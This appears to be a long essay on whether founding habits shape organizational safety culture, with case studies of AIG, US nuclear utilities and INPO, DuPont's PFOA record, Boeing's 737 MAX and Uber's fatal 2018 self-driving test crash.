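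In the spring of 2005, auditors found that AIG had manipulated its earnings. The board forced out Greenberg, the chief executive, and AIG lost its AAA rating. Its AIGFP unit kept selling swaps on CDOs for the rest of the year, with a growing share of the risk in subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit. The *Fact Sheet on AIGFP* cites a report that the unit sold as many of these swaps in the nine months after Greenberg left as in the previous seven years. It blames the new managers for ending the weekly meetings at which Greenberg's team had reviewed risks. Greenberg had an obvious interest in blaming them, and the unit had begun selling the swaps, with their collateral terms, seven years before he left. The timing is still some evidence that the leaders in charge at the time mattered.

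House prices then fell, and from late 2007 the unit's customers demanded collateral. In September 2008 another cut in AIG's credit rating led to demands for more than $20 billion, which AIG could not meet. The government's rescue came to $161 billion. The Commission, quoted by SIGTARP, called the unhedged swaps "a profound failure in corporate governance". It also blamed regulation. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that deregulation had barred state insurance regulators from overseeing the swaps, and that AIG had been able to choose a weak federal regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision.

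Parts of AIG that did not begin as trading businesses made a similar bet. Its life insurance companies lent out securities they owned, and AIG invested money from the programme in mortgage securities, which fell in value and added to the shortage of cash. Outside AIG, the biggest losers on CDOs included Citigroup, Merrill Lynch, UBS and the bond insurers Ambac and MBIA, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. When AIG's unit stopped selling the swaps in 2006, Wall Street firms began keeping more of the risk themselves. Gary Gorton, a finance professor who had designed the unit's model for these deals, told the commission that this "seemed kind of odd", given what the unit had concluded. Commercial banks, stockbrokers and insurers all made the same bet within a few years of one another, so the market they shared probably explains their behaviour more than their origins do.

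## Power companies, navy veterans and start-ups in civilian nuclear power

The nuclear industry is better evidence about safety culture than banking, because a badly run nuclear plant can force people for miles around to leave their homes, while a bank that takes too much risk mostly loses money. In the United States, people from three different backgrounds have entered the industry. Electric utilities, many of which already ran coal and oil plants, built the first fleet of commercial reactors. Veterans of the Navy's reactor programme joined them in large numbers after a serious accident in 1979. More recently, start-ups, many of them founded by people from the technology industry, have begun building new kinds of small reactor.

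### The utilities and Three Mile Island

A reactor is partly familiar to a utility because, like a coal furnace, it heats water to make steam that drives a turbine. But unlike a coal furnace that has run out of fuel, a reactor keeps giving off heat long after operators stop the chain reaction, so they have to keep cooling it.

Early on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island's second reactor in Pennsylvania, and cooling water began to drain out. A light in the control room misled the operators into thinking the valve had closed. According to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, pumps began to shake violently as the water ran low, and the operators turned them off for fear of an explosion. The reactor then drained faster, and part of its fuel melted before someone turned the pumps back on. The accident wrecked the reactor but released little radiation. Investigators for the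 Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, concluded that any effect on local residents' health would be too small to measure.

President Carter appointed the twelve-member President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny. It concluded that the equipment had been good enough and that human failures had turned a minor incident into a major accident. Witnesses repeatedly spoke of a "mindset" in which regulators and engineers assumed that operators could only make a plant safer. Regulators and engineers had carefully studied breaks in huge pipes, which automatic equipment must deal with very quickly. They had paid much less attention to small faults, such as the stuck valve, which develop slowly and need operators who understand the plant.

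Training had not prepared the operators at Three Mile Island for the accident of 28 March 1979. The plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, lacked the expertise to train them alone, so it hired the reactor's supplier for part of the training. The Kemeny Commission found that the supplier's instructors did not know the plant's exact procedures, and that nobody had programmed their simulator to reproduce the conditions of the accident. The NRC's examinations were fairly routine, but the company tended to treat a pass as proof of good training. Shift foremen were busy with paperwork, and nobody systematically checked the valves when shifts changed.

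The commission came close to tracing the accident to habits that utilities had brought from coal and oil plants, but its findings were about what the utilities lacked. It noted that the government had put nuclear power into the hands of existing utilities, although the technology needed managers with "attitudes of a very special character". It doubted that every utility was fit to run a reactor, and recommended that companies meet higher standards of organization and management before they got a licence.

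The Kemeny Commission's report on the Three Mile Island accident attributed the industry's complacency to its experience with reactors. Nuclear plants had run for many years with no evidence that they had hurt any member of the public, and the belief that they were safe enough "grew into a conviction". Schein described this process, in which people stop questioning a habit that seems to work, and it could happen in a company of any origin.

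The NRC's inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, also blamed management more than hardware, according to J. Samuel Walker's history *Three Mile Island*. It criticized the NRC as harshly as the industry, and found that the agency had "virtually ignored" operator training and the quality of utilities' management. The NRC had made many of the same mistakes as the utilities, although it had never run a coal plant.

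The Three Mile Island accident is also weak evidence about utilities' disclosure norms. A congressional adviser thought that Metropolitan Edison had withheld important information on the first day. Rogovin's team blamed confusion and poor communication instead, and found no direct evidence of deliberate concealment. Three of the five NRC commissioners accepted this conclusion.

### Rickover's veterans

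Within two weeks of the Three Mile Island accident, the chief executives of the nuclear utilities had formed a committee to coordinate their response. The committee soon created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that would set standards for running plants and monitor how well utilities met them. INPO opened in January 1980 with an $11 million budget from the utilities and plans to hire 200 people. Walker found that the executives had realized an accident at one badly run plant could destroy the whole industry, and that they wanted to limit the government's role in their management. The Kemeny Commission had also urged the industry to police itself, and suggested INPO as a possible way to do it.

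INPO's first chief executive was Dennis Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral and the first captain of the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear-powered submarine. He came from Admiral Hyman Rickover's programme, which developed the Navy's reactors and trained people to run them. Pate (2015), a former submarine commander who worked directly for Rickover and later ran INPO, recalled in a letter that the programme demanded very high standards, personal accountability and putting safety first. This fits the former submarine engineer's memory that it took three people to open a valve. Pate thought most participants came to see Rickover's methods as their own and to trust others who had served, though some resented the methods.

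By Pate's count, INPO employed 65 veterans of the navy's nuclear programme by about 1990, more than 20 of whom had commanded a nuclear submarine or cruiser. Veterans made up only about one in six of its roughly 400 employees, but nine of its top eleven executives. By the mid-1990s, utilities had hired more than a dozen retired admirals, and at some plants more than half of the control-room operators came from the nuclear navy. Two other retired admirals chaired the NRC in succession from 1984 to 1991.

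The veterans also brought connections. In 1989 INPO was about to launch an international version of itself when an official at the Department of Energy ordered it to stop. Pate got the order on a Friday. The energy secretary, James Watkins, was a retired admiral who had once held the same job under Rickover as Pate. Watkins saw Pate at 7:30 on Monday and had signed a retraction by mid-morning. Shared training made this easier, but such favours should not be counted as part of a safety culture.

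### How INPO put pressure on utilities

INPO had no legal power to close a plant. It set standards, rated each plant against them, and relied on executives' dislike of looking bad in front of their peers. One scholar whom Walker quotes called this "management by embarrassment". Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* argued that this self-regulation was surprisingly successful and stressed communal pressure and a shared industrial morality. The utilities were hostages because the worst-run plant could ruin the rest, so each had a reason to care how the others behaved.

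The method still works in much the same way. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, an interview by Gallier (2026), Place, an INPO executive, said that when inspectors find a serious enough gap at a plant, they write a formal report on it and its causes and help the staff close it. Plants all report the same data, so managers can compare theirs with the rest of the industry. INPO's board is made up of utility chief executives, who expect it to be demanding. Poor performance can be expensive as well as embarrassing. According to Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026), insurers use INPO's practices as a guide to whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

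In 1987 it emerged that operators and shift supervisors at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania routinely slept on duty. The NRC shut the plant for two years, and INPO successfully pressed the utility's board to replace its chief executive and the officials in charge of operations. INPO's pressure could thus reach the top of a company, though in this case the NRC's power to cut off the company's income helped.

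### Performance before and after

American plants ran much better after the accident. Their capacity factor, which Walker defines as the percentage of time they produced power, rose from between 50 and 60 percent in the 1970s to 70 percent a decade later. Automatic emergency shutdowns, failures of safety systems and workers' exposure to radiation all fell consistently after the mid-1980s. Pate remembered speakers at international conferences deriding the American industry, which was among the worst of more than two dozen countries in the 1970s and early 1980s. By 2015 Pate ranked it among the best. Pate thought Rickover's influence had played a major role, as had many people who had never been in the Navy. But Pate had run INPO and admired Rickover, so this is not a neutral judgement.

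According to Camacho, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This is better evidence that INPO helped, but it doesn't show how much of the help came from the submariners rather than from inspections and shared data, which a body with other staff might also have provided.

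At the same time, the NRC expanded its programme of full-time inspectors at operating plants, tightened the licensing of senior operators, required more training on simulators and refused new operating licences to plants without a satisfactory emergency plan. The Nation's account gives most of the credit to this regulation and to the protesters who had pushed for it, and describes the industry's own reforms largely as an attempt to avoid stricter rules.

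Utilities also had financial reasons to improve. Place told Camacho that it costs roughly $10 million to recover from even a simple emergency shutdown, so a company that cared only about profit would want fewer of them. Fear may have been enough to start the reforms, since the executives set up INPO before any submariners arrived to run it. Some of the weaker projects also never opened. By early 1985 utilities had cancelled 28 plants, some nearly finished, for reasons including falling demand, huge cost overruns and, in some cases, very poor construction.

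These causes are hard to separate because every American nuclear utility joined INPO and answered to the same regulator. A better test would compare plants that hired many navy veterans with plants that hired few, and Pate's visits suggest that the number varied a good deal between plants. But the best-run utilities may also have been the keenest to hire veterans, which would weaken the comparison.

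### Whether the new habits lasted

In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, found severe corrosion in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. By then INPO had been monitoring plants for over twenty years. In INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004), an industry advisory group acknowledged that problems had crept in over time at plants like this one, often because of their culture. The group defined organizational culture almost exactly as Schein did. Problems at Davis-Besse in 1977 had also been a warning. After Three Mile Island, the NRC set up an office to analyse operating data so that it would catch such problems before they led to something worse.

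The Nation's article argues that the decline was general and that politicians caused it. After the 1994 elections, the Republican Congress moved to cut the NRC's staff by almost half, and one senator threatened to gut the agency if it did not go easier on the industry. By the late 1990s the NRC was finding far fewer violations and imposing far fewer fines. Better-run plants could also explain the drop in violations, but the article cites a study by three political scientists who concluded that the agency had softened its enforcement considerably. It also cites the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, which counted fourteen near misses at American plants in 2010.

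Davis-Besse is a reason to doubt that an industry can adopt a safety culture once and keep it without continued effort. The Navy had the same trouble with SUBSAFE in the 1980s. But Davis-Besse was one plant, and the United States has had no accident like Three Mile Island since 1979.

### What moving people can change

Hiring people from a careful organization does not by itself make a plant safe. The four men on duty in the control room when the Three Mile Island accident began had all come from the nuclear navy. But they were working with the utility's training, its procedures and its misleading control panel, and their earlier experience did not prevent the damage to the reactor. Later veterans had more power because they ran a body that could grade every plant in the country, and some ran utilities or the NRC. They also arrived just after the accident had convinced executives that the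 old ways were dangerous.

The nuclear industry is fairly good evidence that an industry can be re-imprinted when an accident has shaken it and the newcomers hold senior posts, but poor evidence that moving people works without those conditions. The utilities became open to the Navy's habits only after Three Mile Island. If the same admirals had applied in 1975, the utilities might have hired them as technical experts and changed little else.

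INPO, by contrast, looks like a case of ordinary imprinting, since veterans of the naval programme ran it from the start. By 2015, six of its seven chief executives had come from that programme, and Bob Willard, a retired admiral who had commanded a nuclear-powered aircraft carrier, still led it in 2026. According to Pate, the board chose each of them on merit. Boards can preserve an imprint unintentionally if they judge merit by the people who held the job before. Similarly, Pan, Siegel and Wang found that companies tend to choose leaders who share their founders' attitude to risk.

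### The start-ups

The NRC normally approves new commercial reactors, but the Department of Energy can authorize reactors for research and demonstration. In August 2025 the department chose 11 projects for a pilot programme meant to speed up testing. It aimed for at least three reactors to reach criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, by 4 July 2026.

In April 2026, Camacho asked the nine companies then in the programme about INPO. Only Natura Resources belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. The table gives the companies' answers, along with their progress as described in World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026) and other reports.

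| Company | Position on INPO in April 2026 | Progress since |
|---|---|---|
| Natura Resources | In the supplier programme | Not among the first five to reach criticality |
| Oklo | Hoped to join the supplier programme, perhaps in 2026 | Criticality in August; cleared for unrestricted operation in November |
| Aalo Atomics | Possible, but too early to commit | Criticality on 4 July |
| Deep Fission | Possible, no commitment | The Energy Department approved its safety design agreement, an early step |
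| Last Energy | Possible, no commitment | Not among the first five |
| Radiant Industries, Terrestrial Energy | Replied without saying whether they would join | Not among the first five |
| Antares Nuclear, Valar Atomics | Did not reply | Criticality in early June for Antares, and soon afterwards for Valar |

A fifth reactor, from Deployable Energy, reached criticality on 1 July, so the programme beat its target. Patel (2026) confirmed the count in *Oklo's Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality*. None of the five companies was in INPO's supplier programme in April.

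Their reasons were mostly practical. Aalo's adviser, Jimmy Glotfelty, said the company could not fully commit until it knew how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors, but would use INPO's best practices in the meantime. Place accepted that INPO had developed around large conventional reactors. He also told Gallier that developers understandably wanted to protect their designs, so INPO was negotiating confidentiality agreements with some of them. Dasgupta and David described the same reluctance to share among technologists. A utility running a reactor that someone else designed has less reason to be reluctant. Scott Morris, a consultant who used to work at the NRC, thought newcomers had not seen the benefits of INPO and were more likely to regard it as red tape.

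None of this shows that the start-ups are careless, but their early success is also weak evidence of safety. Their reactors are small, and the first to reach criticality did so in what the Department of Energy called a "zero-power" demonstration, which is a very limited test of how its operators would handle an emergency. Oklo went from breaking ground to criticality in less than a year, and the company and the department both celebrated the speed. But the commercial industry had gone for years without evident harm to the public before Three Mile Island, and the Kemeny Commission thought those years had made it complacent.

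The start-ups' position also creates a gap in oversight. The NRC is moving resources from oversight to licensing on White House instructions. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified plans for fewer inspections by arguing that the industry's safety culture is very strong, and told Camacho that INPO's inspections were far more intrusive than the NRC's. But that argument is based on utilities that have been INPO members for decades. World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the NRC also made it easier for companies to use data from the Energy Department's test reactors in commercial licence applications, though it will still judge each project's safety itself.

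The companies' stage of development may explain their distance from INPO better than their origins do. Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026) reported that TerraPower, another developer of new reactors, became a full operating member in July. TerraPower had received an NRC construction permit in March and begun building a power plant in Wyoming in April. Several other newcomers, including NuScale and X-energy, were already in INPO's supplier programme. Companies that license a plant through the NRC's established routes must meet its training rule, and utilities do so through INPO's accreditation. A start-up may therefore turn to INPO when it needs a licence, an insurer and trained operators, whoever founded it, as DiMaggio and Powell's theory of isomorphism would predict.

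If so, the gap should narrow as more of the pilot companies move towards selling electricity. INPO has difficulty recruiting the start-ups because they have not had an accident of their own, whereas the utilities joined after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

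## DuPont and Boeing: two long corporate histories

People often cite two American companies, DuPont and Boeing, when they argue about whether founding habits last, but the companies' records don't fit the popular stories very well. According to these stories, the chemical company DuPont, which began as a gunpowder maker in 1802, kept its founder's care for safety for two centuries, and the aircraft maker Boeing lost its engineers' habits after it merged with McDonnell Douglas, a large defence contractor, in 1997.

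### The powder mills

Eleuthère Irénée du Pont trained under the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, who had run France's royal gunpowder works. Klein's *Two Centuries of Process Safety at DuPont*, a history by a DuPont employee, describes how du Pont planned the mills on the Brandywine River in Delaware around the explosions he expected. The buildings stood well apart. Each mill had thick granite walls on three sides, with a light roof and an open side facing the river, so that a blast would go over the water. No worker could enter a new or rebuilt mill until a senior manager had run it. The plans required the director's house to overlook the whole plant, and du Pont raised seven children there.

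DuPont issued official safety rules in 1811. Burdick writes in *Gunpowder Industry* that, to avoid setting off the powder, powdermen wore boots held together with wooden pegs and the cart-horses had leather covers on their hooves.

On 19 March 1818 an explosion destroyed much of the works and killed 34 people, by the count in Hagley Museum and Library's *Company Chronology*. William Hulbert du Pont's *Explosions at the Du Pont Powder Mills* reprints an account by the founder's daughter Eleuthera, who was 11 when it happened. In her account, a workman heard a strange noise in the machinery and stopped his mill. The superintendent, who drank, called him lazy and ordered him to start it again. The workman said that the founder, who was away, would never have allowed this. The mill blew up almost as soon as it restarted. Eleuthera wrote more than forty years later and had reason to protect her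 father's name. If she was right, the mills' safety still depended on the founder being there, because the superintendent could overrule a workman who stopped a machine.

Du Pont dismissed the superintendent, and the company banned alcohol from the site. The family continued to share the danger. The founder's father had died in 1817 after fighting a fire at the mills, one of the founder's sons died in an explosion in 1857, and a grandson died in 1884 when a nitroglycerin experiment overheated.

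The work remained dangerous despite all this care. Hagley's researchers counted 288 explosions and 228 deaths at the Brandywine mills between 1804 and 1921, and two of the five deadliest explosions came as late as 1890 and 1915. Klein gives the company's death rate in 1910 as 5.66 per million hours worked. At that rate, someone working 3,000 hours in a year had about a 1-in-60 chance of dying on the job. By 1931 the rate had fallen to 0.09, or about 1 in 3,700 for the same hours.

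The biggest measured improvement in safety came more than a century after DuPont was founded. The company had set up safety commissions in 1911 and a central safety division in 1915. Stabile (2012), in *The Du Pont Experiments in Scientific Management*, traces this systematic work to managers who were trying out Frederick Taylor's efficiency methods. When people alleged that those methods had contributed to two explosions, the managers began to focus on safety. DuPont was also moving into paints and plastics, which probably lowered the death rate too.

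In 1965 another accident, an explosion in Louisville, Kentucky, killed 12 people, and DuPont began regular reviews of what could go catastrophically wrong at each plant. In 1968 it set up a business to sell its safety methods to other companies, which it said had been asking for them.

### PFOA and the neighbours

From 1951 DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used internal documents that emerged in lawsuits to reconstruct what its managers knew. In 1981 the supplier, 3M, told DuPont that the fetuses of exposed rats had eye and nostril defects. DuPont then monitored seven pregnant women who had worked with PFOA. It found the chemical in umbilical cord blood, and two of the babies had eye and nostril defects. Seven births are too few to establish that PFOA caused the defects. DuPont took the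 risk seriously enough to move women out of the unit, but it did not tell the authorities or the neighbours.

In 1984 DuPont employees quietly collected tap water from nearby homes and public fountains and found PFOA in it. That May the heads of nine business units met to decide whether to stop using the chemical, pay to reduce the pollution, or carry on. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they carried on without reducing the pollution, and DuPont more than doubled production. They heard that workers' exposure was within the company's strict limits, but Shapira and Zingales found no discussion of what level would be safe for the neighbours in the meeting's memo.

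American law requires companies to immediately report evidence that a chemical poses a substantial risk. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) learned of the 1981 data only in 2001, from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who was suing DuPont. In the settlement that EPA (2005) announced, DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. Seven of the eight counts were for failing to report risks. EPA (2013) put the theoretical maximum penalty at almost $184 million for the 1981 data alone, but the agency was unsure it could win that in court.

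DuPont admitted no liability and said it had interpreted the reporting rules differently, according to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005). It was also ready to argue that the human data only confirmed animal studies it had already submitted. An independent science panel later linked the emissions to six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. About 70,000 people had drunk the contaminated water, and in 2017 DuPont settled their remaining claims for $670.7 million.

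Shapira and Zingales attribute the 1984 decision to profit. A $1 billion penalty in 2017 was equivalent to only about $100 million in 1984, because money paid later costs less. They calculated that even if managers had foreseen a penalty of that size, polluting would have looked profitable as long as the managers put the chance of punishment below 19 percent. Nobody knows what chance they had in mind. This explanation does not depend on a habit from the company's founding, and 3M also kept what it knew about PFOA from the public, though it began as a mining company.

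### Belle and La Porte

Three fatal accidents in five years suggest that DuPont also failed to keep protecting its own workers from sudden injury, which the PFOA record alone does not show.

In January 2010 a hose carrying phosgene, a poison gas, burst at DuPont's plant in Belle, West Virginia, and killed a worker. The plant was supposed to replace such hoses at least monthly, but this one had been in use for seven months. CSB (2011) found that DuPont had considered enclosing the phosgene area in the 1980s and concluded that this was the safest option. An employee objected in 1988 that the $2 million enclosure would set a precedent for every highly toxic material. A 2004 review again identified the need for an enclosure, and managers put off the work four times. In November 2010 an explosion at DuPont's plant in Buffalo, New York, killed another worker.

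On 15 November 2014, about 24,000 pounds of methyl mercaptan, a toxic gas, escaped at an insecticide unit in La Porte, Texas, and killed three operators and a shift supervisor. CSB's *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019) reports that gas alarms had gone off 32 times in the previous 17 hours. Some staff thought work on a blocked pipe had set them off. The plant had set the alarms to sound at 25 parts per million, above the legal ceiling of 10 for workers, and operators often confirmed leaks by sniffing for them.

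La Porte's safety culture survey covered personal safety, the kind reflected in injury rates, but not process safety, which means keeping dangerous chemicals inside the equipment. After an explosion killed 15 people at a BP refinery in 2005, investigators had warned the industry that a low injury rate is a poor indicator of the risk of such a disaster. DuPont's consulting arm had written survey questions on process safety, but DuPont left them out of the surveys at its own plants. Four months before the deaths, a supervisor at La Porte said "We just have to make it look good," complaining that staff spent their time keeping the number of incidents down.

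De Cuyper and colleagues saw the same kind of change in the social venture they studied, where a founding habit survived but came to serve a different purpose. DuPont's managers had once started up the mills themselves because they knew the danger. Their successors at La Porte still cared about the accident record, but partly because they wanted to protect the number.

### What lasted at DuPont

One reading of this history is that DuPont stayed careful about sudden injuries to workers but never became open about slow harm to people outside the company. The table covers the two parts of that claim separately.

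| | DuPont's workers | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden harm | Strict rules from 1811 and large gains after 1911, but fatal lapses in 2010 and 2014 | After the 1984 gas disaster in Bhopal, India, DuPont quickly redesigned a process to avoid storing the same gas, and told its plants to help communities plan for emergencies |
| Slow harm | Exposure limits for PFOA, and women moved out of the unit | Continued PFOA pollution, with no warning |

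This interpretation is right about how DuPont treated its neighbours. In the mid-1980s, the company acted fast on a gas that could kill them overnight but kept quiet about PFOA, which might make them ill decades later. The interpretation is less accurate about workers, because DuPont protected them from PFOA too, and by 2010 its precautions against sudden injury had serious gaps. The evidence on Bhopal comes from Klein, who worked for DuPont.

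The gunpowder origin could explain this pattern. For a century the family's main experience of danger was explosions that killed people they knew, and nothing in the mills taught them to worry about strangers getting cancer. But the profit explanation predicts much the same thing. Shapira and Zingales argue that the threat to a company's reputation deters it from causing harm that is immediate, concentrated and certain, but not harm that is delayed, dispersed and uncertain. A company with no history in gunpowder would have had the same reasons to neglect the harms in the bottom right-hand corner of the table.

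### Boeing and the merger

People who blame the merger say that Boeing used to be a company of engineers. In their view, McDonnell Douglas was the weaker partner, but its managers came to dominate the merged company and taught it to care more about its share price than its aircraft. Boeing employees joked that McDonnell Douglas had bought Boeing with Boeing's money. Harry Stonecipher, who had run McDonnell Douglas and later ran Boeing, told the *Chicago Tribune* in 2004 that the intent had been to change the culture so that Boeing would be "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". In 2001 Boeing had moved its headquarters from Seattle, near its main factories, to Chicago.

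Stonecipher's remark is unusually good evidence of what a leader wanted, but it doesn't show whether the change caused later accidents. The main test of that is the 737 MAX. Its larger engines affected how it handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. False readings triggered the software on two flights, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 189 and 157 people.

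JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure, faulty assumptions about design and a "culture of concealment" among the main factors congressional investigators identified. The merger account easily explains the pressure, but it explains the faulty assumptions less well because Boeing's engineers made them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic majority staff, covers the merger in its history of the company under the heading "Merging Companies – Changing Cultures", which is followed by the heading "Competitive Pressure".

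That pressure came from Airbus, Boeing's European rival. In December 2010 Airbus launched a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, and the following July American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing put off designing an entirely new aircraft and updated the 737, whose basic design dated from the 1960s. A company still run by engineers would have faced the same choice, though it might have tested the software more thoroughly.

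The regulator matters too. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees do some of the certification work on Boeing's aircraft. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports the committee's findings that this arrangement created conflicts of interest and that the FAA sometimes overruled its own technical experts. The FAA had delegated work to manufacturers' employees long before the merger, but in the 2000s it gave companies more control over the people doing it.

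Boeing also spent more than $40 billion buying back its shares between 2013 and early 2019. Critics see this as proof of the financial culture. But many large American companies with no connection to McDonnell Douglas were doing the same, so investors' demands may explain the buybacks just as well as the merger does.

The careers of Boeing's leaders also fit the story only partly. Phil Condit, who led Boeing into the merger and ran it until 2003, was a Boeing engineer. So was Dennis Muilenburg, who joined the company as an intern and was chief executive during both MAX crashes. James McNerney, who ran Boeing when it launched the MAX, came from General Electric and 3M.

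The earlier history only partly supports the merger account. In 1972 a cargo door blew off a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 in flight, and the company persuaded the FAA to accept an informal promise of repairs instead of issuing a legally binding order. Two years later the same kind of door failed near Paris, and 346 people died, as many as in the two MAX crashes together. But the older Boeing had a similar case. Investigators blamed crashes in 1991 and 1994 that killed 157 people on a fault in the controls of the 737's rudder, which engineers had designed some thirty years before the merger. Boeing had argued that a pilot's actions could explain the second crash.

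In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. The next month, experts published a review of Boeing's safety culture that Congress had ordered after the earlier MAX crashes. They had interviewed more than 250 people and found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff. Many employees doubted that they could report problems without retaliation. The review provides direct evidence about safety culture, which histories of the merger mostly lack, but the experts studied Boeing in the 2020s and could not compare its culture with that of 1996.

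Since then Boeing has reversed some of the decisions that critics blamed. Kelly Ortberg, an engineer by training, became chief executive in August 2024 and based himself in Seattle. In December 2025 Boeing bought back most of Spirit AeroSystems, the fuselage maker it had sold in 2005. The FAA had limited MAX production to 38 a month after the panel blew out, but raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. It also let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety approvals for new aircraft. If Boeing's safety record now improves, the cause could be the new chief executive, the closer supervision or the shock of the 2024 blowout, much as several causes overlapped in nuclear power after Three Mile Island.

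### Choosing the origin after the fact

The merger with McDonnell Douglas is only one possible starting point for Boeing's history. William Boeing made his money in timber, and his company's first large order, in 1917, was for Navy seaplanes. If the MAX had succeeded, a writer could have credited the discipline of building for the Navy. McDonnell Douglas was also a defence contractor, and you would expect former defence staff to ship late and keep thorough records, which is the opposite of what people accuse its managers of teaching Boeing. DuPont's history offers just as many starting points, from Lavoisier's chemistry to the efficiency experiments of 1911.

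Having several origins to choose from makes a match likely even if none of them mattered. Suppose a company has four plausible origins, and each has a 30 percent chance of fitting its later conduct by luck. The chance that at least one fits is

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76.

A writer who already knows the outcome will therefore find an origin that fits it about three times in four. Writers can avoid this by choosing the origin from early records and writing down what it predicts before looking at what the company did.

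A single company's history can disprove a sweeping claim. DuPont's disproves the idea that a founder's care for safety will protect everyone the company later puts in danger. Such a history can also show how a habit changed, but it can't show what would have happened otherwise, such as how Boeing would have developed without the merger.

DuPont can be compared with two companies that had nearly the same origins. In 1913 an antitrust case forced it to give up part of its explosives business to new firms, Hercules and Atlas. Burdick notes that former DuPont executives ran most of both, and that both grew into chemical companies. If the powder mills had a lasting effect, the three should have resembled one another more than they resembled chemical companies that started in other trades, both in their injury rates and in what they told their neighbours.

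## Self-driving cars: one industry entered from several directions

Self-driving cars offer a rough substitute for rerunning DuPont's or Boeing's history with a different founder, because companies with different pasts built much the same machine at about the same time. Three American companies have left the fullest records. In 2009, Google started the project that became Waymo, with engineers from the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams that had won robot-car races run by the Pentagon's research agency. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, started Cruise in 2013, and General Motors (GM) bought it three years later. Uber, the ride-hailing company, set up its self-driving unit in 2015.

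All three fitted cars with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and wrote software to predict what everything nearby would do next. They tested on public roads under the same federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but state rules differed and a company could choose where to test. In December 2016 Uber began offering self-driving rides in San Francisco without the permit that California required. The state cancelled the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona, where it could test without applying first.

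### Uber and the Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars, a modified Volvo, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the car did second by second.

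The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched between labelling her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and it discarded the record of her earlier positions each time the label changed. Uber had not programmed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although it trained its human operators to watch for them. With 1.2 seconds left, the software predicted a crash. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard at all if that could make the crash less severe but not prevent it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

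That left the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to respond to the emergency, but Vasquez was streaming a television show on a phone. The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It also found that Uber's "inadequate safety culture" had contributed, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight.

Several of Uber's decisions had left Vasquez as the only safeguard. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber had switched the system off because its radar and Volvo's used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. It solved both problems within nine months of the crash.

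Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber car carried a driver and a second person who logged the software's mistakes. Uber then gave the logging to the driver, along with a simpler tablet for it. The company told investigators that the change let it run more cars. The driver now had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings. In the few checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 people breaking the rule against phones. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez, who had completed the same test loop 73 times.

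Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 staff but no operational safety division and no safety manager. The head of operations, who had no experience of safety management, did that job as well. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, the unit had a technical team for system safety but no formal safety plan, and relied on Uber's company "norms". One of the eight norms was "We make bold bets", and none mentioned safety.

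Senior managers had also been warned, according to *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018). Days before Herzberg died, Robbie Miller, who worked on Uber's self-driving trucks, emailed them that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day" that February.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all its road tests and commissioned an internal and an external review. When it resumed in December 2018, it tested on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and kept below 25 mph. Each car had two operators, the Volvo's own braking system stayed on, and a camera system sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also removed the one-second delay and changed the software to account for jaywalkers. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the point of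 impact.

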